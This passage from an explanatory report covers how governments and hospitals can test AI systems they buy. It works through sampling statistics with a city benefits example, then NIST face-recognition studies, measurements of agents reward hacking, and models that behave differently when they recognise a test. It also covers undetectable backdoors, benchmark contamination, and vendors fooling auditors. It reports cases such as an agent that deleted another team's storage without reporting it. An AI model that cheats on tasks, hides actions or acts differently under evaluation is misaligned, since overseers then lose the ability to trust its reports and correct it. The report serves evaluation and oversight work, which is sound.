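A buyer needs data, technical staff and time to follow the procedure. University of Minnesota researchers found that 61% of hospitals tested their predictive models for accuracy and 44% tested them for bias. Hospitals with less money and expertise were less likely to test, and more likely to buy off-the-shelf models that might not suit their patients. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, a review of published studies, lists a lack of dedicated staff and too few cases among the obstacles in rural areas. Bielick and colleagues accept that under their approach "those least able to evaluate are most in need of protection."

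Separate tests also repeat work. If 200 counties each spend 150 hours testing the same software, they spend a total of 30,000 hours, and the vendor has to support 200 trials. Some of that repetition is useful, because a product may fail in one county and work in another, but the counties don't each need to design a test method and write scoring software.

Pooling cases would help with both problems. Bielick and colleagues propose networks in which similar hospitals combine their validation data, especially for rare conditions. Thirty hospitals with 20 cases each would have 600, enough to reveal faults that none of them could detect alone. A good average could still hide a failure at one hospital, so each should also check its own results. Vendors would also be more tempted to train on a shared set, and someone would have to guard it and replace old cases. The National Institute of Standards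 and Technology (NIST) is taking on a similar job for AI models, which it will grade in selected areas using exclusive data, Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. Its grades could help a buyer choose between models, but not between two products built on the same model.

Bielick and colleagues would also require vendors to supply ready-made tools for local validation. The buyer would have to provide the cases and set the pass mark; otherwise the vendor would be testing itself. An outside assessor could check the tool once for all customers, which would take much less expert work than repeating the whole test at each site.

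Joint purchasing lets governments split the cost of testing as well as the cost of the tender. In a cooperative agreement, one state runs the competition and negotiates a contract that other governments can adopt. The lead state can afford a more thorough test than a small town could, and has more bargaining power. But the Federation of American Scientists warns that such agreements can lock many jurisdictions into the same terms. If the lead state does not secure the right to retest, every town that joins will lack it too. The lead state should therefore share its test and results, and let each new participant run a short trial on its own cases before committing.

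Central testing services take buyer testing furthest. In August 2025, GSA launched USAi, a platform where federal agencies can try generative AI models, and presented it partly as a way to explore models before deciding what to buy. By June 2026, more than 25 agencies were using it, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year (Bordoloi, 2026, *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies*). NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes an agreement to produce guidelines for testing before deployment and tools that agencies can use to measure performance afterward.

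USAi spares agencies from building their own test environments, and GSA can employ specialists whom a small agency couldn't. Palmer says that agencies were "solving the same problems over and over" and that GSA will now handle acquisition and testing so that agencies can "rapidly turn the key." But an agency that relies on GSA's tests alone won't learn how the system performs on its own cases. GSA also began charging for USAi in September 2026 and wants more agencies to adopt it, so it is not a disinterested tester.

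Central services can also disappear. GSA's Office of Evaluation Sciences had completed more than 120 evaluations for agencies since 2015, but Ho and colleagues report that it no longer exists. They suggest that foundations fund an independent nonprofit to evaluate AI, modeled on MDRC, which has tested American social programs since the 1970s. This nonprofit would depend less on any one administration and, unlike USAi, could serve states and cities.

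If a hospital can't test a system even with help, Bielick and colleagues question whether it should use the system at all. Not using it is a sensible default when the software decides who gets treatment. That default is harder to defend when a hospital has too few staff to watch its patients closely, because even an imperfect warning system might catch some who would otherwise deteriorate unnoticed. Such a hospital could use the software only for common conditions on which larger hospitals have tested it thoroughly, and leave rare ones to its doctors.

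## What testing from the outside can establish

An assessor with only black-box access to an AI system can find failures, estimate how often they happen, and compare competing products. How much the results prove depends mainly on how the assessor chose the test cases and how many there were.

Suppose a city receives 200,000 benefit applications a year and wants to buy software that marks each one as eligible or ineligible. Staff would quickly pay the applicants it marks eligible and put the rest in a slower queue for review. The city's assessor can access the software only through a trial account.

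### Finding failures

A failure is the easiest result to interpret. If the vendor claims that an applicant's nationality has no effect on the answer, the assessor can submit the same application twice, changing only the nationality. AI systems can answer the same question differently each time, so the assessor should run each version several times. If the software marks the applicant eligible 19 times out of 20 with one nationality and 3 times out of 20 with the other, the claim is false. The vendor can't blame some other difference between the applications, because there was none, and the assessor didn't have to look inside the model.

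The assessor can deliberately test cases that might cause trouble, such as applicants with handwritten payslips, double surnames or three part-time jobs, rather than choosing cases at random. One confirmed failure proves that the problem exists, and the city can ask the vendor to fix it before signing.

But a search like this doesn't show how common failures will be in ordinary use. If the system fails on 40 of 500 deliberately difficult applications, the failure rate across all 200,000 could be far below 8%, or higher if the assessor tested the wrong kinds of application.

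### Estimating how often the system fails

To estimate a rate, the assessor draws 300 applications at random from last year's files, and experienced caseworkers decide the right answer for each. The software gets 270 of them right, or 90%. A different 300 would probably have given a slightly different score, so the assessor should report a range. If p̂ is the share correct in a sample of n cases, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

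p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

With p̂ = 0.9 and n = 300, the interval runs from 86.6% to 93.4%. More exact formulas move each end by about half a percentage point. If assessors repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the software's true accuracy. For the city, this range means about 13,000 to 27,000 wrong answers a year.

That is precise enough to reject some claims. If the vendor had advertised 95% accuracy on applications like the city's, the result would be strong evidence against that claim, because software that accurate would score this low in fewer than one test in a thousand. The result would not rule out a claim of 92%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many cases, because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of cases.

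Some failures are rarer and more serious. The software might, for example, attach one applicant's bank details to another applicant's file. Suppose that this never happens in the 300 trials. The true rate may still be above zero. If the software makes the mistake with probability p on each application, the chance of one clean trial is 1 − p, and the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

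(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, the assessor can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 1%, by what statisticians call the rule of three. For a system used 200,000 times a year, a 1% rate would still mean 2,000 failures a year.

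| Random trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a year this would allow |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 20 |

These figures are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever a series of operations is reported without complications. Drug safety specialists use it too, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it also works for subgroups. If only 30 of the city's 300 applications came from disabled people, finding no failures among them puts an upper limit of about 10% on the failure rate for disabled applicants, which is too high to be reassuring.

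Software can process 30,000 applications quickly, but checking the answers by hand, at half an hour each, would take 15,000 hours, more than a year's work for seven caseworkers. Testing for very rare failures is therefore practical mainly when a computer can check the answers, as it could with bank details that don't match the name on the file.

### Comparing products and groups of applicants

Suppose a second product gets 258 of the same 300 applications right, four percentage points fewer than the first. If the products had been tested on different applications, two equally good products would have scored at least that far apart about 13% of the time. Because they were tested on the same ones, the assessor can ignore the 253 applications that both got right and the 25 that both got wrong. Of the other 22, the first product was right on 17 and the second on 5. If the products were equally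 good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split this uneven would happen less than 2% of the time. The city can therefore be fairly confident, without paying for more test cases, that the first product is better.

When a buyer compares many products, the top score tends to overstate the winner's accuracy. If ten products were all truly 90% accurate and made unrelated errors, the best score among them on a 300-case test would average nearly 93%. The city should test the winner again on fresh cases before it writes an accuracy figure into the contract.

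Comparing groups of applicants takes many more cases. The city may want to know whether the software misses eligible people more often when they apply in Spanish than when they apply in English. A miss here means marking a truly eligible person as ineligible, so only truly eligible applicants count toward the sample. If the miss rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of eligible applicants that the assessor needs from each group is about

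n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a gap that doesn't exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For miss rates of 10% and 14%, the required sample is 7.84 × 0.2104 / 0.0016, or about 1,030 eligible applicants in each group.

If half of all applications are eligible, caseworkers have to check about 2,060 from each group. At half an hour per application, checking both groups would take one caseworker roughly a year. That time is easier to justify given the errors' effect on applicants. If 20,000 eligible people a year apply in Spanish, the extra four percentage points would put 800 more of them in the slow queue.

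A smaller test, with 150 eligible applicants from each group, would fail to detect this gap more than four times out of five. A report of "no significant difference" between groups is therefore almost worthless unless it also gives the sample size. Larger gaps are much easier to detect. Telling a 10% miss rate from a 20% one takes only about 200 eligible applicants from each group.

### What the calculations assume

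These figures hold only if the assessor chooses cases at random, each case is a separate trial, and the cases resemble those the software will process. A vendor that supplies the test cases can pick ones its product handles well. A city can also bias the sample by accident. If its archive contains only completed applications, the test leaves out everyone who gave up halfway, and their circumstances may be the most complicated.

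To save time, an assessor might take 30 real applications and make ten versions of each by changing the names and dates. If the software treats all ten versions of an application alike, the 300 trials provide only as much evidence as 30, and an assessor who finds no failures can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 10%, instead of 1%. Including several applications from one household causes a milder form of the same problem.

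Last year's applications may also differ from next year's and from those in another city. Software can perform better on a test than in use if its training data included the test questions or if it behaves differently during a test.

The caseworkers' answers also have to be right. If they are wrong on 3% of the cases, perfect software would score only about 97%. A second caseworker should therefore recheck every case where the software and the first caseworker disagree, plus a random sample of the cases where they agree. Rechecking only the disagreements could raise the software's score but never lower it.

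### NIST's tests of face recognition

NIST, the US standards institute, tests face recognition in a way that meets several of these conditions. Each vendor submits its algorithm as sealed software, and NIST runs it on photographs the vendor has not seen. NIST doesn't examine how the algorithm works, so its access is black-box, but it keeps the test data from the vendor, which an assessor testing a product on the vendor's servers can't do.

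Some of the tests are one-to-one, as when a border gate compares a traveler with a passport photo. Others are one-to-many, as when police search a database for an unknown face. A false negative is a failure to match two photos of the same person, and a false positive is a match between photos of two different people. The algorithm gives each pair of photos a similarity score, and its operator sets the minimum score that counts as a match. Lowering that minimum reduces false negatives but increases false positives. A fair comparison of algorithms therefore holds one error rate constant and compares the other. The city should do the same with its benefit software, since a product could avoid missing eligible applicants by marking nearly everyone eligible.

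Face recognition is also unusually easy to test on a large scale because the tester already knows who is in each photograph, while the city has no comparable source of known answers. Ten thousand photos of different people make almost 50 million pairs that can be checked for false positives. Those pairs aren't fully independent, since each photo appears in thousands of them, but a tester can still use them to measure very rare errors.

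NIST used this advantage in a 2019 study of demographic differences. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*, it tested nearly 200 algorithms and measured their accuracy for people of different sex, age, and race or country of birth. NIST found that the accuracy of most algorithms varied between groups. In one-to-one matching, the rate of false positives, in which the software accepts a stranger as the person being matched, was often 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

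The study is good evidence that outsiders can detect a serious bias without access to an algorithm's code or training data. It also found that the differences depended on the algorithm, its use and the data it received, so a buyer needs results for the product on offer. General claims that face recognition is biased, or that the industry has fixed the problem, are of little use in judging one vendor's software. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* has a table, last updated in March 2025, that summarizes how both kinds of error vary with age, sex and race in one-to-one matching.

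Repeating the tests lets NIST track progress. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in May 2026, error rates and demographic gaps were both falling among the newest algorithms in a related evaluation of software that estimates people's ages. SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026) reports that in August, the French company Idemia announced that it had come first in most of the latest one-to-many tests, including a search of photographs of 12 million people. The company also said it had cut its errors in identifying people from visa photos by more than 40% since its 2025 submission, according to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026).

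These claims are more credible than a vendor's own test results because NIST ran the tests. But first place and a 40% cut in errors are both relative measures. Errors fall by 40% whether they drop from 10 to 6 per 1,000 searches or from 10 to 6 per million, and 6 per 1,000 would still be unacceptable for many uses. A police department should look up the error rates for the kind of photograph it will use.

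### Measuring how often AI agents cheat

Checking whether an AI agent has done its work honestly is harder than checking whether two photographs show the same person. The security startup Gray Swan measures how often agents reward hack, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. If the city gave an agent a target for clearing its backlog, the agent might mark applications as reviewed without reading them.

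Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in early December 2026, includes cheating rates for 20 models, each averaged over 25 scenarios. The company keeps the test items private. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted 9,100 megabytes of data that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

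OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. The rate was 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, between 8.0% and 19.5% for Google's Gemini 4 models, and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. The seven models with the lowest rates were all from OpenAI or Anthropic.

A buyer should give more weight to large differences between systems than to small ones. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so its true rate could be nearly twice the published figure. Opus 5.5 is clearly more honest than Gemini 3.8 Flash on tasks of this kind, but it may not be more honest than Gemini 4 Neon, which has a rate of 8.0% and an interval that probably overlaps with that of Opus 5.5. The test repeats each variant of a scenario five times, which helps show how consistently an agent behaves in that situation but not how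 it would behave in situations outside the 25 tested.

Mistakes in detecting the cheating add to the uncertainty. Detection usually relies on people or other AI models, and Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both can be unreliable. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an AI monitor to read agents' reasoning and actions, and revised it several times to reduce false alarms. Because the monitor may still have missed some cheating, AISI treats its results as lower bounds on cheating.

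These mistakes matter most when cheating is rare. A monitor that wrongly flags 2% of honest runs would give a 2% cheating rate for an agent that never cheats. If the same monitor also missed one in five cheating runs, an agent that cheated in half of its runs would appear to cheat in 41% of them, an error that would not change a buyer's decision. Efroni's solution is to plant shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. This makes the measurement more reliable for the planted shortcuts, but an agent may also find shortcuts that nobody planted.

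Gray Swan also holds public competitions in which people try to break models' safeguards. According to its website, 4,508 participants have made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 participants ever succeeded, so almost three-quarters found no breaks, even though the group found more than 157,000. If a city hires one tester for a week and gets a clean report, the result probably reflects the tester's persistence more than the software's safety.

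These results don't measure how often the city's own software would cheat. The scenarios are a selection of Gray Swan's, and a model that cheats in 4.1% of them won't necessarily cheat on 4.1% of benefit applications. A good result on one hazard doesn't imply a good result on another. When Gray Swan tested whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in material they read, Google's newest models were among the strongest. The tracker can help the city decide which underlying models to examine more closely and which dangers to test for in the finished product.

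### Whether the system is right every time

Most test scores measure the share of questions a model gets right on one try, so they can hide how likely someone who relies on it repeatedly is to get at least one wrong answer. A family that has to renew its benefits every quarter goes through the city's software four times a year. If the software is right 97% of the time and its errors are random, about 11.5% of eligible families will get at least one wrong decision each year (1 − 0.97⁴).

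*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark Google published in November 2026, is designed to measure this kind of reliability. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three variations. The variations change the wording, the objects or the layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

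The researchers tested 18 models. The five best answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and in every family they gave at least one correct answer in four. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variations, their average fell to 85.8%, with GPT-6.2 Astra the highest at 92.4%. The least consistent of the 18 models had a gap of 80 percentage points between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time, so a buyer shouldn't assume that a product is reliable because the leading models are.

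The drop for the best models is roughly what the multiplication above would predict, so it doesn't necessarily reveal a new weakness. Buyers can still use it to learn in advance what to expect from repeated use.

These scores don't estimate how often models fail on everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues wrote the original questions in May and June 2026 and kept only those that at least one of five models then available got wrong at least once in four tries. This was a sensible way to find failures, but it made the exam harder than a random sample of easy questions would have been. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google is extending the search with a three-week public contest, with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that the leading models still fail.

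Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. This matters to the city because benefit applicants send in photographed payslips, scanned leases and forms with ticked boxes. An assessor who typed the contents of these documents into the software would skip the step where it may be most likely to fail. The test cases should therefore include the original images, even the crooked and blurry ones.

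The city can also use this method by submitting each application several times, changing only details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the attachments. If the software marks the same applicant eligible one time and ineligible another, at least one of the answers is wrong, and no caseworker has to work out which. A computer can count these contradictions across 30,000 applications, more than the city could afford to check by hand. Software that is consistently wrong would pass this test, so the city still needs the 300 applications that its caseworkers have checked.

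## What testing from the outside cannot rule out, and what deeper access adds

The city's benefit software could pass every test that an assessor can run through a trial account and still have a serious fault. The input that triggers the fault may be very rare, or the test questions may have been in the software's training data. The vendor may give the assessor different answers from those other users get, or the model may behave differently during a test. Testing more inputs helps with rare faults up to a point, but it does little about the other problems.

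### Rare triggers and hidden backdoors

If a rare failure is an accident, its rarity limits the damage. Suppose a bug appears only when an application combines three unrelated features, each present in 2% of applications. It would affect 1 application in 125,000, or one or two of the city's 200,000 a year. A sample of 300 would almost certainly miss it, but the city could probably tolerate it.

A rare trigger is much more dangerous if someone knows about it, because a dishonest applicant could use it every time. Its frequency in last year's files would then not predict its frequency in next year's. Someone may even have planted the trigger as a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets the holder of a secret key change a model's answer by slightly changing the input.

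Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on its own records and finds it accurate, but the company sells applicants tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval. The researchers proved that the bank could not expect to discover this by black-box testing, whatever tests it chose.

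The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist. A computer can calculate such a function easily but can't feasibly reverse it. Nobody has proved that they exist, but digital signatures and most of modern cryptography depend on them. If they do exist, then for any procedure that trains a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), a malicious trainer can produce a backdoored version that satisfies

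|Pr[T accepts the honest model] − Pr[T accepts the backdoored model]| ≤ ε(n)

for every efficient black-box tester T. Here n is roughly the length of the secret key, and as n grows, ε(n) becomes smaller than 1/n, 1/n² or one over any other fixed power of n. A tester is efficient if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of n. It can choose each question in light of the previous answers, so the theorem also covers tests that nobody has invented yet.

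The proof shows that anyone without the key who found an input on which the two models differ would also have forged a digital signature. If a tester could do no better than guess a 128-bit key, a billion guesses would succeed with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰.

White-box access helps only partly here. An assessor who examined the model's internals might notice the extra machinery, which the researchers made no effort to hide, but couldn't find an input that activates it. Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that no efficient test can detect, even with the full model and its training data. They proved this only for two simple kinds of network with a single hidden layer, under more specific cryptographic assumptions, and describe it as a proof of concept. The result doesn't settle whether someone could hide a backdoor equally well in a large language model.

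The theorem describes what a malicious trainer could do and is no evidence that any vendor has done it, though an honest vendor could unknowingly pass on a backdoor if it built its product on someone else's model. Testing can still find ordinary bugs, because no cryptography hides them. The city's accuracy estimate also holds if the test was fair, because a backdoored model has to behave like one without a backdoor on ordinary inputs. If it gets 90% of ordinary applications right in the test, the backdoor doesn't change that figure.

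A buyer may also be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyzed a method that adds random noise to each input and averages the answers. It works only if the buyer knows roughly how large the malicious changes are, and too much noise makes the model less accurate. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites 2025 work by Goldwasser and others on removing backdoors without detecting them. As its title indicates, backdoors from corrupted training data are a separate case, and the 2022 paper suggested that those would probably be detectable.

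### Test questions the model has already seen

A model can do well on a public benchmark because its training data included the answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents one case. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks drawn from real problems in open-source software, and developers had used it since 2024 to show how well their models write code. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting results on the benchmark.

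OpenAI used its GPT-5 model to question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For certain tasks, each could reproduce the original programmer's fix or exact details of the problem, which indicates that all three had been trained on some of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One required a setting that was not in the task description, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned about the setting from the software's release notes.

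The grading was also faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an older model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Some tests rejected correct solutions for not using a function name that the task had never specified. With that many flawed tasks, a model with no prior knowledge of them would struggle to score above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, and further gains might have reflected memory more than skill. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, but later audited it and estimated that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken too.

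The city can avoid most of this problem by testing on its own unpublished applications, but not if it relies on benchmark scores in a vendor's brochure. An outside assessor can try to make the model recite the benchmark questions, as OpenAI did, but a model may benefit from having trained on questions it can't recite. To check properly, the assessor needs to see the training data.

### Vendors that know which questions come from the auditor

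Auditors usually announce themselves or are easy to spot, so a vendor can treat their questions differently. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching the advertisements on its platforms. According to Reuters, Meta had tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, and had deleted the ads those searches would find. The regulators would have seen a cleaner platform than ordinary users did. This case concerned advertisements, not the answers of an AI model, but it suggests that the risk is more than theoretical.

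Hiding a problem may take very few false answers. Suppose that an auditor compares the approval rates of two groups and accepts a gap of up to ε. If the true gap on the auditor's questions is d, and the smaller group has n_min questions, the vendor has to falsify at least

(|d| − ε) × n_min

answers to pass. With 200 questions for each group, two false answers can be enough to hide a gap one percentage point above the limit. An auditor can include questions whose honest answers they already know, but 20 such questions among the 400 would expose a vendor that falsified two answers less than 10% of the time, even if it couldn't tell which questions they were.

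Godinot and colleagues propose a way to make cheating harder. The vendor must first answer many more questions than the auditor will check, and commit to its answers. The auditor then uses cryptography to retrieve a secret selection of those answers without the vendor learning which. To be reasonably sure of passing, the vendor would have to falsify many more answers, which would make it more likely to be caught. The method requires little extra computing and no change to the model, but the vendor has to cooperate. A regulator can demand that cooperation, while a small city would have to negotiate for it.

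Auditors also need something to compare the answers with. According to *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023), an auditor with access to a single interface cannot detect manipulation if the manipulated answers meet the fairness threshold, and so can establish only that the interface complies. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) concludes that auditors need prior knowledge of what a likely set of answers looks like. The city has some of this knowledge because its caseworkers have already decided the same applications. It might also ask another customer to run a few of the same cases through the live product.

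A vendor can also be honest during the audit and change the model afterward. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) considered a vendor that keeps its answers to the audited questions, in case the auditor repeats them, but may change all the others. They proved that if the model is flexible enough to fit any data, no strategy for choosing questions protects the auditor better than choosing at random. Such a model's answer for one applicant implies nothing about its answer for the next. In experiments, they also found that more flexible models were harder to audit robustly, and they hope the result will persuade regulators to ask for more than black-box access.

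Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much unfairness such a vendor could add. In the worst case, it can widen the gap between two groups' approval rates by at least

(N − B) / s_max

where N is the number of people whose answers the vendor would want to change, B is the number of people the auditor can check, and s_max is the size of the larger group. Suppose that each group has 1,000 people and that the software approves half of each. The vendor could widen the gap by approving the 500 people it had rejected in one group and rejecting the 500 it had approved in the other, so N is 1,000. Even if the auditor checks the 400 most useful cases, the vendor can still create a gap of 60 percentage points. Checking 900 would cut this to 10.

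This worst case assumes that the vendor can build any model it likes. In Verma and colleagues' experiments with real models, the vendor could do less damage, and larger audits reduced the damage further. A real vendor would also have to explain a sudden 60-point gap to its customers. But a smaller change might go unnoticed for years if nobody repeated the audit.

Asking the software to explain its decisions doesn't solve the problem either. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a remote AI service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin color but blames their shoes. The paper proves that for any single decision, a dishonest service can give an explanation that fits the person and the decision but leaves out the real reason. False explanations must contradict at least some of the service's other decisions, but in an experiment on credit data,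 a user who asked repeated questions had little chance of finding a contradiction. The city should therefore give more weight to paired tests, such as submitting the same application with two nationalities, than to the reasons printed on a decision letter.

### Models that recognize tests

Even if a vendor is honest, its model may recognize a test and behave differently. Developers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and they now discuss it in the system cards they publish with new models. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal activity appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use, though with only modest effects on behavior so far. In June 2026, Anthropic reported significant evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5, which the model did not always express in words. An update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions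 that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

A buyer needs to know how much a model's behavior changes when it recognizes that it is being tested, but an outside tester may be unable to tell. Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025 and found low rates of deception, but couldn't rule out that evaluation awareness was partly responsible, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025).

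In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that offered a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. If the effect is general, the 4.1% cheating rate that Gray Swan measured for Fable 5.2 could understate how often it cheats in ordinary work.

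Anthropic can look deeper than an outside tester because it has access to its models' internals. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that the company used tools that interpret a model's internal activity to check whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. It found signs of this in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic barely reports whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, since 43% could mean many trivial changes or many important ones.

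More realistic tests should help. The city could mix its test cases into a batch of ordinary applications, in the same format and at the same time of day, or examine how the software handles live cases during a pilot.

### What each further kind of access adds

Casper and colleagues argue that, without further assumptions, nobody can ask a black-box system a finite number of questions and guarantee how it will behave. More access gives an assessor other kinds of evidence.

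Even a little grey-box access can help. If the benefit software reveals the probability behind each answer, the assessor can look for errors first among applicants the software marks eligible with 51% probability, rather than 99%. Being able to test the parts of a system separately also helps. A vendor's filter may block a harmful answer that the underlying model would have given, and an assessor who can switch off the filter learns how much the system's safety depends on it.

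White-box access makes the search for failures much more efficient. A program can use the calculations inside a model to work out which small changes to an input would change the output most, then work toward a failure instead of guessing. These searches can find nonsensical-looking inputs that a human tester would never try. People and black-box programs find other failures, often using ordinary language, so Casper and colleagues recommend combining white-box and black-box testing.

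An assessor with white-box access can also study what information the model uses. Casper and colleagues describe a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If nothing in its internal activity distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones, that is stronger evidence that it doesn't do this than any number of sample conversations. The city could check for nationality in the same way. But finding nationality there wouldn't prove that the software uses it to make decisions, and the techniques for interpreting models are still imperfect.

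Training the model further can reveal abilities that its developer tried to remove. Several studies that Casper and colleagues cite found that training on a few harmful examples could almost entirely undo a language model's safety training. This matters most to a buyer whose vendor lets customers adapt the model, because another customer or the buyer's own staff could accidentally undo the safeguards.

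Outside-the-box access lets an assessor answer questions that no examination of the finished model can settle. Training data can reveal whether the model saw the test questions, or whether the people who labeled the examples came from one narrow group. The developer's test results show what the developer has already examined and where it found problems, so the assessor can spend time elsewhere. Development records can show whether the vendor fixed a fault at its source or only trained the model to pass the test that revealed it.

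Black-box testing has some advantages over deeper access. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, it works for any kind of model, creates fewer security risks, and is certain to reflect how the system would behave in practice. The last claim is too strong, because vendors and models can both behave differently during a test. But even an assessor who has studied a model's weights still has to run it on the city's applications to find out how many it gets wrong.

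Vendors worry that deeper access will expose their secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that assessors work on the developer's premises, as international nuclear inspectors do, or send their tests to run on a model they can't copy. A developer could also give assessors a mock model to practice on, then run their finished tests on the real one. Casper and colleagues point out that developers already try to hire researchers from their competitors, so employees may be more likely than auditors to spread secrets.

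### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, arranges these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit of a leading AI developer can justify. The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | What it requires | What the assessor can conclude | What they could still miss | Cost | Readiness in January 2026 |
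|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks with one system, including several versions, output probabilities, and filters on and off; some internal documents | Standard tests found no dangerous ability or glaring gap in this system | Abilities that are hard to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of grey-box access to key systems; training records, incident reports, staff interviews | The company ran its tests as described and followed its own rules in the cases examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
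| AAL-3, high | Several years of white-box access to all models, with continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | The company is very unlikely to be hiding a major training run or safety gap | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised hardware suppliers | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware and tamper-evident records; several independent teams; short-notice inspections | The company is complying, even on the assumption that it would cheat if it could | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown weaknesses in cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

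AAL-1 goes further than a trial account, but the auditor still takes most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor would rely more on direct evidence and would also check that the company deploys the model they examined. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-2 still needed agreed methods and better ways to protect companies' secrets, so AAL-1 is the only one of the four levels that a buyer can be confident is available now.

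The levels mainly help a buyer interpret an audit report. An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That conclusion depends on the length of the test, the methods the auditor tried and the company's honesty.

Auditors would expect to uncover most deliberate concealment only at AAL-3 and above. According to the paper's timetable, a buyer who suspects a developer of lying can't yet buy an audit that would settle whether it is. Most buyers also couldn't pay for one. Even an AAL-1 audit would cost as much as a county's $300,000 software contract, so these audits make sense mainly when a developer's many customers share the result.

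### Checking a secret model with hardware or mathematics

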